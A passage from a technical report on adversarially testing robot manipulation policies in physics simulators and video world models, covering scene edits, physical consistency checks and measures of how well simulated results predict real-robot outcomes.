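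Even in EmbodiedStudio's scenes, about a fifth of the loose objects moved too far before any robot had touched them. When the coding agent worked without feedback from the simulator, that share rose to about two fifths, while the score for task requirements fell by only one point. A scene can therefore seem ready for a task even though its objects will shift or roll once the physics simulation starts. If a policy then reached for a rolling bottle and missed, the test would attribute the scene's fault to the policy.

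### SafeVerse

*SafeVerse* (Wang, 2026) combines reconstruction, hostile edits and retraining. It starts with a short video of a real place. A model that processes images and text identifies the objects and the layout, and the software builds a matching scene in the video game Minecraft. Wang says this takes minutes and produces a working copy in which doors open, lights switch on and furniture moves.

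The next step is to edit the scene to serve an attack goal. A door that used to open may now need unlocking, which tests whether the agent notices that an action has failed and looks for another way. An object may now look like something else, which tests recognition. Furniture may block a planned route, which tests whether the agent can replan.

When the agent fails, SafeVerse retrains it by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to make successful actions more likely. In the main example, a chair blocks the only path to the goal, and the agent fails at first. After training, it can recognise the obstacle and either find a way around the chair or move it. If the chair really blocks the only path, the agent can reach the goal only by moving it.

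Wang illustrates this with recordings and gives no success rates, reconstruction errors or results from a physical robot. The chair example therefore doesn't show whether the agent learned to deal with obstacles in general or only with this chair in this room. In other experiments that the EmbodiedGen V2 paper summarises, a policy trained in a single generated scene did 41.1 percentage points worse in unfamiliar scenes than in familiar ones, while the gap was 2.6 points with 50 training scenes. A SafeVerse user would need to keep some edits out of training and test on them afterwards. Saving the original policy would also be important, because the success rate after retraining applies to the retrained policy and not to the one that failed.

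Using Minecraft limits what the tests can cover. The "rich physical interaction rules" that Wang credits it with are the rules of a game. Standard Minecraft builds its world mostly from cubes one metre wide and updates it 20 times a second, while LIBERO's physics engine takes 500 steps a second. Most blocks have no weight and stay in the air when a player removes whatever was under them. Creatures and dropped items fall and collide, but only as upright boxes that never tip over, and the game does not compute the force between a fingertip and a bottle.

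SafeVerse is therefore suited to testing decisions, such as which object to fetch, which way to go, and what to do about a locked door. Unless someone replaces the game's physics, it cannot test whether a grip slips, a glass tips over or a drawer jams, and users cannot meaningfully make a bottle heavier. It may also get the width of gaps wrong. On a one-metre grid, an 80-centimetre gap between a table and a wall either widens to a metre or disappears, so a robot could fail to cross the virtual copy of a room that it can cross in reality. A policy trained on real camera images might also fail only because SafeVerse's images are blocky.

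### Kinds of edit

Most simulators allow the same kinds of edit, however the world was made. Each kind tests something different, and most require a second change to keep the scene consistent.

| Edit | Example | What it tests | What else may need to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object property | A bottle weighs 0.8 kg instead of 0.5 | Grip and control of the load | Inertia, centre of mass |
| Geometry | A mug has a wider handle | Choice of grasp | Collision shape, mass, inertia |
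| Appearance | A cabinet is the colour of the wall | Recognition | Friction, if the new look implies a new material |
| Obstacle or layout | A box stands in front of the cup | Planning, avoiding collisions | Resting positions, words such as "next to" |
| Instruction | Two objects swap roles | Use of language | Success rule |
| Task constraint | A time limit, or a forbidden zone around a laptop | Speed, caution | Success rule, what the policy is told |

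*SimFoundry* makes some of these edits automatically. It can replace an object with another that has the same function, such as replacing a basket without handholes with one that has them. It can also rearrange the scene or propose new tasks for the same objects.

A layout edit can make a familiar action dangerous. *EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot clearing a desk, where picking up an object is harmless unless something heavy rests on it. *EnvTrap* pairs each such trap with a control scene in which the heavy object stands beside the other one. This scene looks about as unusual but contains no danger. If a policy causes harm only in the trap, the unfamiliar look of the scene is probably not the reason.

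Editing the instruction can make it unclear what counts as success. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies eight kinds of edit in tests of simulated two-armed robots, including one that deletes the target object's name from the instruction. If several objects then fit the instruction, the old success rule penalises a robot for choosing a reasonable object other than the original target.

Time limits and forbidden zones change the rules of the test instead of the world. If the policy isn't told about a new rule, it moves as before, so the tester can apply the rule to recorded rollouts without running the simulator again. EmbodiedStudio's scoring programs can recompute results from logged data in this way. But it is unfair to fail a policy for entering a zone that wasn't marked in either the instruction or the camera images. If the tester adds a warning, the policy may move differently,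 so the tester needs to record new rollouts.

### Edits before and during a rollout

An edit made between rollouts tests whether the policy can do the task from a new starting scene, which its cameras can usually show from the first image. An edit made during a rollout tests whether the policy notices a change and adjusts. This is hard for many VLAs. If someone moves a cup just after the camera takes an image, the arm keeps moving towards the cup's old position until the next image arrives.

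Three of Tian and colleagues' edits interfere with the robot while it moves, without changing the objects in the scene. The first overrides a gripper command, the second delays one arm's commands, and the third makes one hand let go during a handover before the other is ready. These edits simulate faults in motors, software or coordination.

Making such edits at a fixed time can make a comparison unfair, because three seconds into a rollout, a fast policy may be lifting the cup while a slow one is still reaching for it. Tying the edit to an event, such as the gripper closing, puts both policies in the same situation. Tian and colleagues use event-based timing for the gripper and the handover. They measure arm delays in requests to the policy (four in one example), which don't convert directly to seconds of network delay.

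A sudden edit can also do something that never happens in reality. If software moves a cup 10 centimetres in one time step, the cup may end up inside another object, and the engine may fling it out, as PhysX did with the can in the basket. Moving the cup over half a second, at the speed of a hand, makes this less likely. Edits to mass need similar care, because a jug under a running tap gets heavier gradually, but a bottle in mid-air does not suddenly gain 300 grams.

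People are a likely cause of changes during a task, but the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists human behaviour among the things that simulators represent poorly. A cup sliding across a table is easy to simulate, but the person pushing it is much harder, because they might pull back when the robot's arm comes near.

### What has to change together

Inertia is an object's resistance to changes in its rotation, and it depends on how the object's mass is distributed. If a bottle's mass rises from 0.5 to 0.8 kg and the distribution stays the same, its inertia must also rise by a factor of 1.6. If the edit changes only the mass, a given twisting force accelerates the bottle's rotation 60 percent more than it should, and the bottle may swing out of a grip that would hold in reality. If the extra mass is water at the bottom, the centre of mass also moves.

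Changes in size have larger effects. If the density stays the same and every dimension grows by a factor s, then:

new mass = s³ × old mass

new inertia = s⁵ × old inertia

A mug that is 20 percent larger in every direction therefore has about 1.7 times the mass and 2.5 times the inertia.

The collision shape also has to match the visible shape after an edit. Suppose an adversary widens the handle of a mug and the software replaces the handle's collision shape with a single convex piece. The cameras show an opening, but the physics engine treats it as solid, so a robot finger aimed correctly at the opening will hit an invisible surface. Redividing the edited shape into several convex pieces can prevent this, and drawing the collision shape over the camera image makes any remaining mismatch easy to see.

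After an edit, the scene should stay still when no robot is acting on it. The five-second gravity test for EmbodiedStudio would work here too, and Liu and colleagues wait 30 seconds to check that a trap does not spring by itself. This check is best run in the same physics engine as the test. SimFoundry settles its scenes in PyBullet and then exports them to other simulators, whose contact rules may move objects that were still in PyBullet. Settling may also undo part of the edit. If a ball rolls 15 centimetres before it stops, the tester needs to record its final position and check that the instruction still describes the scene.

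The success rule has to fit the edited task as well. Zhao and Yang changed the layouts of 20 tabletop scenes without changing the code of the success rules. EmbodiedStudio's rules were correct about 84 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 60 percent for rules from three other systems. In a separate test on recorded attempts, EmbodiedStudio's rules never accepted a failure, but they rejected 14 of 40 successes. Half of those rejections happened because the rules were too strict about objects coming to rest, for instance when a mug was still swinging slightly on its hook. An adversarial search using such a rule would report these successes as failures.

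### When an edit is a fair test

A consistent scene may still be one that no robot will ever encounter. Liu and colleagues ask five volunteers whether each layout could plausibly occur and keep it only if all five agree. This works for visible features, but for mass and friction, a tester can weigh the objects at the site, measure their surfaces, and limit edits to the ranges found there. Combinations need a separate check, because a paper cup and a mass of 0.8 kg may each be within range even though a 0.8 kg paper cup is unrealistic.

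The edited task must also remain solvable. Liu and colleagues require that the usual action cause harm in the trap scene and complete the task safely in the other two. This does not show that the robot could finish the task safely in the trap, although the dataset includes successful runs that avoided the danger. Policies caused harm in 79 to 93 percent of the traps, but that rate applies only to scenes selected because the usual action is harmful in them.

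The clearest way to show that a task is possible in the simulator is to complete it once, either with a reference controller that reads the objects' exact positions from the simulator or with a person steering the simulated robot. The attempt must use the same robot, time limit and forbidden zones as the policy, and it must not exploit a simulator error, such as an object sticking to an open gripper. Repeated failure is weaker evidence that the task is impossible, because the controller may be bad at it.

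A reference controller that knows every position may solve a scene in which the cameras cannot see the target. A person who solves the same scene by steering the robot with only its camera images shows that the policy had enough information. Liu and colleagues come close to this test by requiring that the target be visible at the start and by asking people to identify hazards from the images and instructions. People's accuracy on 30 scenes was 95.7 percent, with safe and dangerous scenes weighted equally.

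Proof that a scene is solvable can also let a search keep scenes it would otherwise discard. Zhao and colleagues' adversary discards scenes in which all four of the policy's attempts fail. With a reference controller, it could keep those that the controller solves, which may contain the policy's most consistent failures.

Software can reject some bad edits before the test starts. EmbodiedGen V2 accepts instructions in ordinary language, such as "put an apple on the table", and changes the scene only if the object has support and does not overlap with others. Otherwise, it leaves the scene unchanged and returns an explanation. These checks do not show that the robot can still do the task, so the reference controller remains necessary.

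Finally, someone else must be able to repeat the test. Tian and colleagues save the edit, the random seeds, the policy version and the simulator build before each run, then record during the run whether the edit took effect. This proved worthwhile, since only 63 of the 74 planned combinations of task, policy and edit produced valid evidence. Zhao and Yang freeze each version of a scene together with the software that runs it, so that later updates cannot change old results.

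Tian and colleagues also fix the order of their tests in advance, and no result influences a later edit. In an adaptive search, each edit depends on earlier results, so a small numerical difference in one rollout can change the edits that follow. The same random seeds may therefore not reproduce the sequence, and the log has to contain each edited scene in full, including where the objects came to rest.

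## Checking that the simulator predicts the real robot

A scene with the right masses, shapes and success rule can still give the wrong result, because the policy may behave differently in it than on the real robot. A small error in the simulated lighting can change where the arm reaches, which changes the next camera image and the next movement. Testers therefore check the whole simulation with a paired test, running the same policy under matched conditions in simulation and on hardware and comparing the outcomes.

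The simulated and real tests need the same instruction, time limit, success rule and camera positions. The simulated arm also has to follow commands as closely as the real one. *SimFoundry* had to make the simulated arm's controller stiffer than the real one's to achieve this. It also gave each object 25 starting positions, spread over the same area of the table in both settings, but did not always match the individual positions. Without that match, a test can compare success rates but can't show whether a particular scene has the same outcome in both settings.

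### Measures of agreement

Suppose that testers have a real success rate x and a simulated success rate y for each of N policies. The Pearson correlation measures how close the points (x, y) come to a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the policies. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relation. The Spearman rank correlation, ρ, applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their success rates, so it measures only whether the simulator puts the policies in the right order.

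Spearman treats all swaps of neighbouring policies alike, even though confusing two nearly equal policies does little harm. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) weights each mistake by the real difference between the policies:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ v(i, j)

The violation v(i, j) is |xᵢ − xⱼ| if policy i scores lower than policy j in only one of simulation and reality, and 0 otherwise. The formula averages each policy's largest violation over all the policies, and a lower result is better.

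| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |

In this example, the simulator ranks B above A, although A's success rate on the real robot is 0.20 higher. It orders the other two pairs correctly. The MMRV is therefore (0.20 + 0.20 + 0)/3, or 0.133. The Spearman correlation is 0.50 and the Pearson correlation is 0.62. If A's real success rate were only 0.61, the Spearman correlation would still be 0.50, but the MMRV would fall to 0.007.

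These measures don't change if the simulator lowers every policy's success rate by the same amount. In one of SimFoundry's tasks, the robot opens a drawer, puts a marker inside and closes it. Three policies succeeded in 48, 60 and 32 percent of real attempts, but in 4, 20 and 0 percent of simulated ones. The Pearson correlation is still 0.915, and the MMRV is a perfect 0.

A developer using this simulator to choose between the three policies would pick the right one, but an adversary would have trouble with it. Zhao and colleagues' adversary, for example, gets no reward for a scene in which all four attempts fail. If all scenes are equally hard, a policy with a 4 percent success rate fails all four attempts in about 85 percent of scenes, compared with 7 percent at the real rate of 48 percent. The search would therefore discard most ordinary scenes as too hard.

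Comparing only a few policies also makes agreement by luck more likely. A simulator that ordered policies at random would put three policies in the correct order one time in six, and four policies one time in 24. With five policies, it would reach a Spearman correlation of at least 0.7 about 12 percent of the time.

### Three simulators and one robot

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulated benchmarks with the same real robot. VLA-Arena runs on MuJoCo and has tasks graded by difficulty. SIMPLER (2024) runs on SAPIEN and is designed to reproduce real test setups, including how the robot looks and responds to commands. REALM runs on Isaac Sim and combines realistic images with controlled changes to the scene.

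The researchers tested five VLAs: π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 and N1.7. The real robot was a DROID setup, a widely used configuration with a single Franka arm that was also used to collect a large public dataset of demonstrations. The nine tabletop tasks included picking and placing, rotating objects, and opening and closing things. In each task, the researchers made four kinds of change: to vision (blur, contrast and lighting), to the layout, to the wording of the instruction, and to the object, which they replaced with one the policy had not seen. They ran 20 simulated and 5 real rollouts for each combination of policy, task and change, and 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real rollouts in the whole study.

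The table gives the Spearman correlation between each simulator's ranking of the five policies and the real one.

| Simulator | Vision | Layout | Language | Unseen objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.000 | 0.800 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.200 | not available | 0.400 |
| REALM | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

REALM has the best average, the best Pearson correlation (0.785) and the lowest MMRV (0.030), but each simulator comes first for at least one kind of change. VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real ranking perfectly when the wording changed, but was unrelated to it under visual changes. A good correlation for one kind of scene edit therefore doesn't guarantee a good one for another, even in the same simulator.

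Small differences between these correlations mean little, because each real success rate comes from about 45 rollouts (five for each of nine tasks). For a policy that succeeds half the time, that gives a standard error of around 7 percentage points. For layout changes, REALM ranked only π0 and GR00T N1.7 in the wrong order. The MMRV of 0.008 implies that their real success rates differed by 2 percentage points, or about one rollout.

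The researchers also asked whether mismatched objects could explain the differences between simulators. In REALM, they took the task of putting a banana in a box, replaced the banana with corn, a zucchini, a hotdog, a carrot and a cucumber, and briefly fine-tuned the policies for each object. The success rates changed, but the policies' ranking did not. They conclude that the realism of the simulator as a whole matters more than the exact object. However, they tested only one task, with six long, thin foods. The three simulators also differ in physics, images and objects, so the comparison can't show which of these produces better agreement.

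### Whether the same changes cause the failures

For an adversary, the order of the policies matters less than which changes hurt a given policy most. *A Practical Recipe* measures this with a normalised sensitivity. For one policy in one environment, let S be the success rate under a certain kind of change:

sensitivity = (highest S − this S) / (highest S − lowest S)

The highest and lowest S are taken over all kinds of change. If a policy succeeds 70 percent of the time under visual changes, 60 percent with new wording, 50 percent with a new layout and 30 percent with unseen objects, its sensitivities are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The table gives the averages over the five policies.

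| Kind of change | Real robot | REALM | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.540 |
| Layout | 0.679 | 0.644 | 1.000 | 0.670 |
| Language | 0.241 | 0.473 | 0.031 | 0.340 |
| Unseen objects | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.297 | not available |

No sensitivity can exceed 1, so an average of 1.000 means that this kind of change was the most damaging one for all five policies. On the real robot, the most damaging change was unseen objects. In VLA-Arena, it was layout, and unseen objects did fairly little damage. An adversary looking for failures in VLA-Arena would therefore mostly move objects around, and would run few tests with the new shapes that cause the most damage on the real robot. In SIMPLER, which has no unseen objects, it could not find that weakness.

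The problem with VLA-Arena may be its unseen objects rather than its physics or images. The researchers used similar visual, layout and language changes everywhere, but took unseen objects from each simulator's own set, and VLA-Arena's may be easier. They also replaced REALM's original layout test, which moved only the surrounding clutter, with one that moves the target object, so the agreement on layout applies to the revised version. An adversary's results also depend on such choices, because it can find failures only among the edits available to it.

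Normalising also hides the size of the effects. A policy whose success rates range from 50 to 52 percent gets sensitivities from 0 to 1, as does one whose rates range from 10 to 90 percent. A tester would need to see the success rates before concluding that a simulator has found the right weakness.

### Fine-tuning the policy for the simulator

A policy trained on real images may fail in simulation just because the images look unfamiliar. To reduce this effect, the researchers fine-tuned the policies on a few demonstrations of each task in REALM and repeated the simulated tests. The average Spearman correlation rose from 0.700 to 0.875, and the MMRV halved to 0.015. The average error in the sensitivities fell from 0.110 to 0.041.

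The researchers tried fine-tuning with 5, 10 and 20 demonstrations per task, and 10 gave the best overall agreement. With 20, the ranking of the policies was still reasonable, but the sensitivities matched reality less well than with no fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the policies had started to memorise the simulated tasks and so reacted less to changes such as new wording. The best number probably depends on the tasks and the simulator. To find it as the researchers did, a tester would also have to collect real results for comparison.

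Fine-tuning also complicates adversarial testing, because the tuned policy is not the one that will run on the real robot. Some of the policies became worse at stacking cubes after fine-tuning. An adversary could find a weakness that fine-tuning introduced, or miss one that it removed, so testers should use the original policy when re-creating a failure on hardware.

The comparison covers five policies on one type of robot, and the researchers say it should not serve as a definitive ranking of simulators. With only five policies, the rise from 0.700 to 0.875 amounts to correcting the order of a few of them in each of four rankings.

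### Comparisons with other people's real trials

Two other benchmarks use results from RoboArena, a project where evaluators at different sites compare policies on real DROID robots, instead of running new hardware trials. One is RoboLab. Yang and colleagues designed its 120 tabletop tasks to test three abilities: recognising things by colour, size or type; counting or understanding relations such as "left of"; and carrying out procedures such as stacking or turning an object upright. All the policies they tested had learned robot control from real DROID data. According to their project page, about 31 percent of the words for objects in the tasks do not occur in DROID's instructions.

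Each policy attempted each task ten times. The software records success, partial progress, and mistakes such as grasping the wrong object. On the most complex tasks, π0.5 succeeded 13.5 percent of the time but earned 44 percent of the available credit, so it often completed part of a task. With vaguer instructions, its overall success rate fell from 28.0 to 15.3 percent.

RoboArena had ratings for four of these policies. RoboLab ranked them in the same order (a Spearman correlation of 1.00), and the Pearson correlation was 0.68. The real trials used different scenes and tasks, so this is not a paired test. The Pearson figure is also hard to interpret, because RoboArena's ratings are Elo scores, which are calculated from head-to-head comparisons and need not rise linearly with success rates. The result supports using RoboLab to tell strong policies from weak ones, but it gives little evidence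 of whether a particular RoboLab failure would happen in reality.

The second benchmark is part of *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026), a collection of more than 230,000 indoor scenes built for several physics engines. For picking up objects, simulated success correlated closely with success in 752 real RoboArena trials (Pearson 0.96, Spearman 0.98). A Spearman correlation of 0.98 requires at least eight policies, unless some of them tie. For opening and closing things, the correlations were positive but much less certain, because there were fewer real trials.

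Again, the real and simulated scenes differed, and so did the scoring. In simulation, the robot had to lift the object at least one centimetre, while the real results used RoboArena's partial scores. The simulated comparison also depends on the wording of the instruction, so a correlation measured with one set of verbs might not hold with another. With verbs common in DROID's instructions, π0 came within 1 percentage point of π0.5, but with other verbs the gap was 14 points.

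### Which conditions go with success

Yang and colleagues also looked for the conditions that matter most to a policy. They varied the lighting, textures, camera positions and object positions at random in two simple tasks that involve putting a banana, or a banana and a cube, in a bowl. They then trained a neural network to estimate which conditions θ are likely, given that the robot succeeded. By Bayes' rule:

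p(θ | success) ∝ p(success | θ) × p(θ)

Here p(θ) describes how often the test used each condition. If the tester moves a camera by random amounts and nearly all the successes come from small movements, the estimated distribution has a sharp peak near zero, and the policy probably depends on that camera's position. The method can handle many conditions at once, but it shows only an association, and only within the range the tester chose.

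The peak in success was sharp for the wrist camera and broader for the external one. π0.5 succeeded in 60 percent of attempts when the wrist camera was moved and 85 percent when the external camera was moved. For π0-FAST, the figures were 25 and 45 percent. Success was also most likely when objects were about half a metre from the robot's base, probably because the arm reaches that distance easily.

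π0.5 succeeded in 90 to 100 percent of attempts in every lighting condition. π0 succeeded in 70 percent of attempts in dim light and never in strong shadows or overexposed scenes. Yang and colleagues describe the policies as robust to lighting, but this is true mainly of π0.5.

Kim and colleagues also found that lighting had little effect on π0.5. Covering the wrist camera reduced its success rate to 2 percent, compared with 20 percent for the external camera. On the real robot in *A Practical Recipe*, visual changes, including lighting, reduced performance least on average. This gives the lighting result some support from hardware, but the evidence here for the wrist camera comes from two simulators. A tester could check the wrist camera's effect with fairly little effort by shifting the real camera a few centimetres and repeating an easy task.

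### Good averages and wrong details

SimFoundry ran its own real trials in the places it had reconstructed. It tested five policies on four easier tasks and three fine-tuned policies on three harder ones. Each policy had 25 real and 25 simulated rollouts per task, for a total of 725 of each. Averaged over the seven tasks, the Pearson correlation was 0.911 and the MMRV was 0.018.

The SimFoundry team also ran the same policies in PolaRiS, an earlier system for reconstructing real scenes, using object models from SimFoundry. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real results averaged only about 0.31 over six tasks. It couldn't be calculated for the seventh because every policy scored zero in simulation. On the task of putting a cup in a bowl, the policy that did worst on the real robot did best in PolaRiS. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PolaRiS, which agrees better with reality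 after a little fine-tuning on simulated data, and the team did none. Still, it shows that results can differ even when the objects are similar.

SimFoundry measured its high correlation on policies trained on real data. It also trained policies entirely in simulation, and one of these, for a two-armed robot, put rubbish in a bin in 97 percent of simulated attempts in the reconstructed scene but in none of the real ones. A policy can learn to rely on features that exist only in the simulator, and this can't be detected by measuring agreement on other policies.

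In *WorldComposer*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026) report a Pearson correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real results for scenes built from panoramic photographs. They compared four types of policy on three tasks: setting tableware, opening a microwave and folding cloth. Each task had four levels of difficulty, from familiar conditions to a new scene with a new object. They ran 100 simulated and 20 real trials for each combination, or 4,800 and 960 in total. The simulated tests apparently used policies trained on simulated demonstrations, and the real tests used policies trained on real ones. If so, the correlation describes how well simulation predicts the success of a training method rather than of one finished policy.

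The figure of 0.91 also comes from averaging each policy's results over the three tasks. Without that averaging, the correlation over all 48 combinations is about 0.80. The reason is clearest at the hardest level, where these are the success rates averaged over the four policies, in percent:

| Task | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Setting tableware | 32 | 39 |
| Opening a microwave | 37 | 55 |
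| Folding cloth | 32 | 10 |
| Average | 34 | 35 |

The averages are almost identical because the simulator underestimated how well the robots would do with the microwave and overestimated how well they would do with the cloth. An adversary choosing tasks in the simulator would have had no reason to prefer cloth, even though it was by far the hardest task for the real robots. The differences in training may explain part of these errors, but so may the physics, because soft objects are harder to simulate than rigid ones.

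The correlations so far come from quite different comparisons:

| Simulator | Policies | Real evidence | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 5 | About 45 rollouts per policy and kind of change | 0.785 | 0.700 |
| RoboLab | 4 | RoboArena ratings from other scenes | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| MolmoSpaces (picking) | At least 8, barring ties | 752 RoboArena trials in other scenes | 0.96 | 0.98 |
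| SimFoundry | 3 or 5 per task | 725 rollouts in the reconstructed scenes | 0.911 | not reported |
| WorldComposer | 4 types | 960 trials, with apparently separate training | 0.91 | not reported |

The table does not show that MolmoSpaces is more accurate than REALM, because the MolmoSpaces figure covers one skill, while the REALM figures are averages over four kinds of deliberate change. Correlations also tend to be higher when the policies differ widely in ability, because large differences are easier to detect. The same cautions apply to correlations for video world models.

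### From ordinary scenes to extreme ones

A simulator's correlation of 0.9 with real results doesn't establish that an adversary's results can be trusted, because the correlation is calculated across policies, while an adversary keeps the policy fixed and compares scenes. A simulator can rank the policies correctly and still be wrong about which scenes are hard.

Policies A, B and C again have real success rates of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. Suppose that in 2 percent of scenes, all three always succeed on the real robot but always fail in simulation because of a contact error, and that the simulator is exactly right everywhere else. The simulated success rates are then 0.78, 0.58 and 0.48. The Pearson and Spearman correlations are both 1, and the MMRV is 0. Yet every simulated failure in those scenes is a false alarm, and an adversary that searches for scenes where the policy always fails will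 keep returning to them.

The opposite error is just as hard to detect. If, in a small share of scenes, the policies always succeed in simulation and always fail on the real robot, the correlations are again perfect, but the adversary skips those scenes.

A high correlation makes some problems less likely. If the simulated cameras were badly placed or the arm ignored some commands, the policies would probably not rank in the same order as on the real robot across many tasks. A tester can therefore use a paired test on ordinary scenes to reject a poor simulator before running a search. But this test gives little evidence about extreme scenes, where the simulator may be much less accurate, as PhysX was with thin-walled baskets.

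The simulator can also agree with the real robot much less within a group of hard scenes than it does overall. Much of the correlation in Lu and colleagues' results arises because familiar conditions are easier than new ones, both in simulation and in reality. An adversary has to make finer distinctions, such as whether a new mug or a new cloth causes more trouble, and at the hardest level the simulator got this kind of distinction wrong.

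### Paired data from the scenes an adversary selects

To find out whether a simulator is accurate enough for a search, a tester needs real rollouts from the range of scenes that the search can reach. A reasonable sample would include:

- ordinary scenes, drawn at random;
- scenes that the adversary reported as failures, also drawn at random, because hand-picking the most convincing ones would make the simulator look better than it is;
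- scenes with edits of similar size in which the simulated policy succeeded.

The tester would re-create each scene, measure the masses and friction, and run the same policy several times in the simulator and on the real robot. Repeating the reported failures would show how many are false alarms. Repeating the simulated successes would show how many real failures the search misses, which the tester can't learn from the reported failures alone. Comparing the ordinary scenes with the edited ones would show whether agreement gets worse as the edits get larger.

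The results are most useful as success rates for individual scenes. The tester can then calculate, for example, how often the policy failed on the real robot in scenes where it failed at least three times out of four in simulation. This rate may differ between kinds of edit, as rankings did in VLA-Arena, so mass, layout and appearance need separate figures. If the tester uses the data to correct the simulator, they need new scenes to check the corrected version fairly.

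With 20 scenes of each type and five real rollouts per scene, such a test takes 300 real rollouts. Sandhu and colleagues achieved 14.8 rollouts an hour with manual resets. At that rate, the test would take about 20 hours of robot time, plus the work of building the edited scenes. The estimate would still be rough. If 10 of the 20 reported failures were real, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 27 to 73 percent. If 18 were real, it would run from about 68 to 99 percent, which is enough to conclude that most of the failures this adversary reports in this simulator are real.

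## Testing inside a video world model

A robot may have to handle a towel, a jug of water or an object held in someone's hand. Physics engines simulate these less reliably than rigid objects, and their properties are hard to measure. A video world model does not need these measurements because it has learned from recordings what a robot's cameras usually show after each movement.

### How the model replaces the physics engine

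Software converts the movements that the policy chooses into planned positions of the gripper. From these positions and the recent images, the video model generates the next images, and the policy acts on them as if they came from real cameras. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, write the prediction as a product of probabilities:

p(x₁, …, x_N | x₀, a₁, …, a_N) = p(x₁ | x₀, a₁) × … × p(x_N | x₀, …, x_N₋₁, a_N)

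Here x₀ is the real starting image, a₁ to a_N are the movements, and x₁ to x_N are the predicted images. The model draws each new image from a learned distribution, so the same movements can produce different videos. Most such models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step.

Each predicted image also becomes an input for the next prediction, so errors can accumulate. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* reduces this problem by adding a little noise to the earlier images during training, so the model learns to handle imperfect inputs. Jeon and colleagues train their model on both its own predictions and real recordings. The real recordings matter because a model trained only on its own predictions can produce convincing video that follows the robot's commands poorly.

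RoboWorld calculates the arm's position from the policy's commands alone, and no part of the loop computes forces. A table would stop a real arm that pressed against it, but the calculated arm keeps going, so the policy receives joint readings for a position that a real arm could not reach.

### What testers gain and lose

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) gives three reasons for using video models rather than physics simulators. Physics simulators need a 3D model of every object, they have trouble with people and soft objects, and making their images look like real camera images can take months.

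Preparing a video model can be much quicker. For *Interactive World Simulator*, one person spent about six hours per task recording a robot handling objects such as a rope or a pile of small pieces. Training then took about 18 hours on one graphics card. The model generates 15 images a second on a consumer card and stays stable for more than ten minutes, though the images are only 128 pixels wide.

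The main drawback of testing in a video model is that the tester can't set physical properties such as mass or friction. A 0.5 kg bottle and a 0.8 kg bottle can look identical in the first image, and the model will show whatever usually happened to similar bottles in its training data. A tester therefore can't use it to find the mass at which a grip starts to slip. The model also doesn't provide contact forces, and the tester has to estimate distances from the images.

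Testers usually edit the scene by giving an image editor a written instruction, such as "add a teacup". This makes it easy to add an object that has no 3D model, but hard to move a cup by exactly three centimetres.

It is also harder to prove that an edited task is possible. In *Interactive World Simulator*, a person can attempt the task by steering the arm with a handheld device, but the video model may wrongly show the attempt succeeding.

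### Predicting failure from one image

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a forerunner of the Veo study, describes a method that uses no rollouts. The method edits the first camera image of a task and measures how unfamiliar the edited image is to the policy.

An image editor makes four versions of each edit, such as a black bin added beside the objects. A vision-language model picks the best version, or rejects all four. The policy's network then turns the image into a list of numbers, and the method measures its distance from the lists for the most similar training images. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the image counts as an anomaly.

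The threshold comes from the policy's known success rate. Majumdar and colleagues tested two policies that each grasped objects successfully about 65 percent of the time under ordinary conditions. They therefore chose a threshold that about 35 percent of ordinary images exceed. For each kind of edit, the prediction is:

predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited images above the threshold

If 90 of 100 edited images exceed the threshold, the predicted success rate is 10 percent.

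The researchers checked the predictions in more than 500 real trials. They made twelve changes: three colours of light, three table colours, four distracting objects, a person standing near the table, and a different table height. The Spearman correlation between the predicted and real rankings of these changes was 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 and 19 percentage points, respectively. Each real rate came from only about 20 trials, so an error of 10 points is close to what chance alone would produce.

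Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65 percent to about 10 percent, while having a person near the table made little difference. The researchers then collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the policy was predicted to do worst. After further training, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions.

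The method assumes that unfamiliar images lead to failure, so it can't detect that a bottle is heavier if it looks the same. It also can't show how the policy will fail. The edits have flaws too. Changing the light leaves the shadows as they were, and an object added to the overhead image may not match the one added to the wrist camera's image.

### The Veo study

Choromanski and colleagues also edit images, but then run the policy in the edited scene. They trained Veo 2, Google DeepMind's video generator, on robot recordings until it could predict images from planned robot positions. Their robot has two arms and four cameras, and the model generates all four views together.

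The first tests covered ordinary conditions, using eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes in a compartment of a box. The tests used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some instructions had typing errors or were in another language. People watched each eight-second video and marked it as a success or a failure. The simulated results ranked the eight versions accurately and correlated strongly with real-world results, but the success rates were lower than in the real world.

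Next, the researchers edited the overhead image, and a second version of Veo generated matching views for the other cameras. They made four kinds of change:

- a red, green or blue cloth as the background;
- a soft toy about 8 to 10 centimetres long, as a distraction;
- a soft toy about 25 to 30 centimetres long;
- a new object for the robot to handle, such as a teacup or a pink brush.
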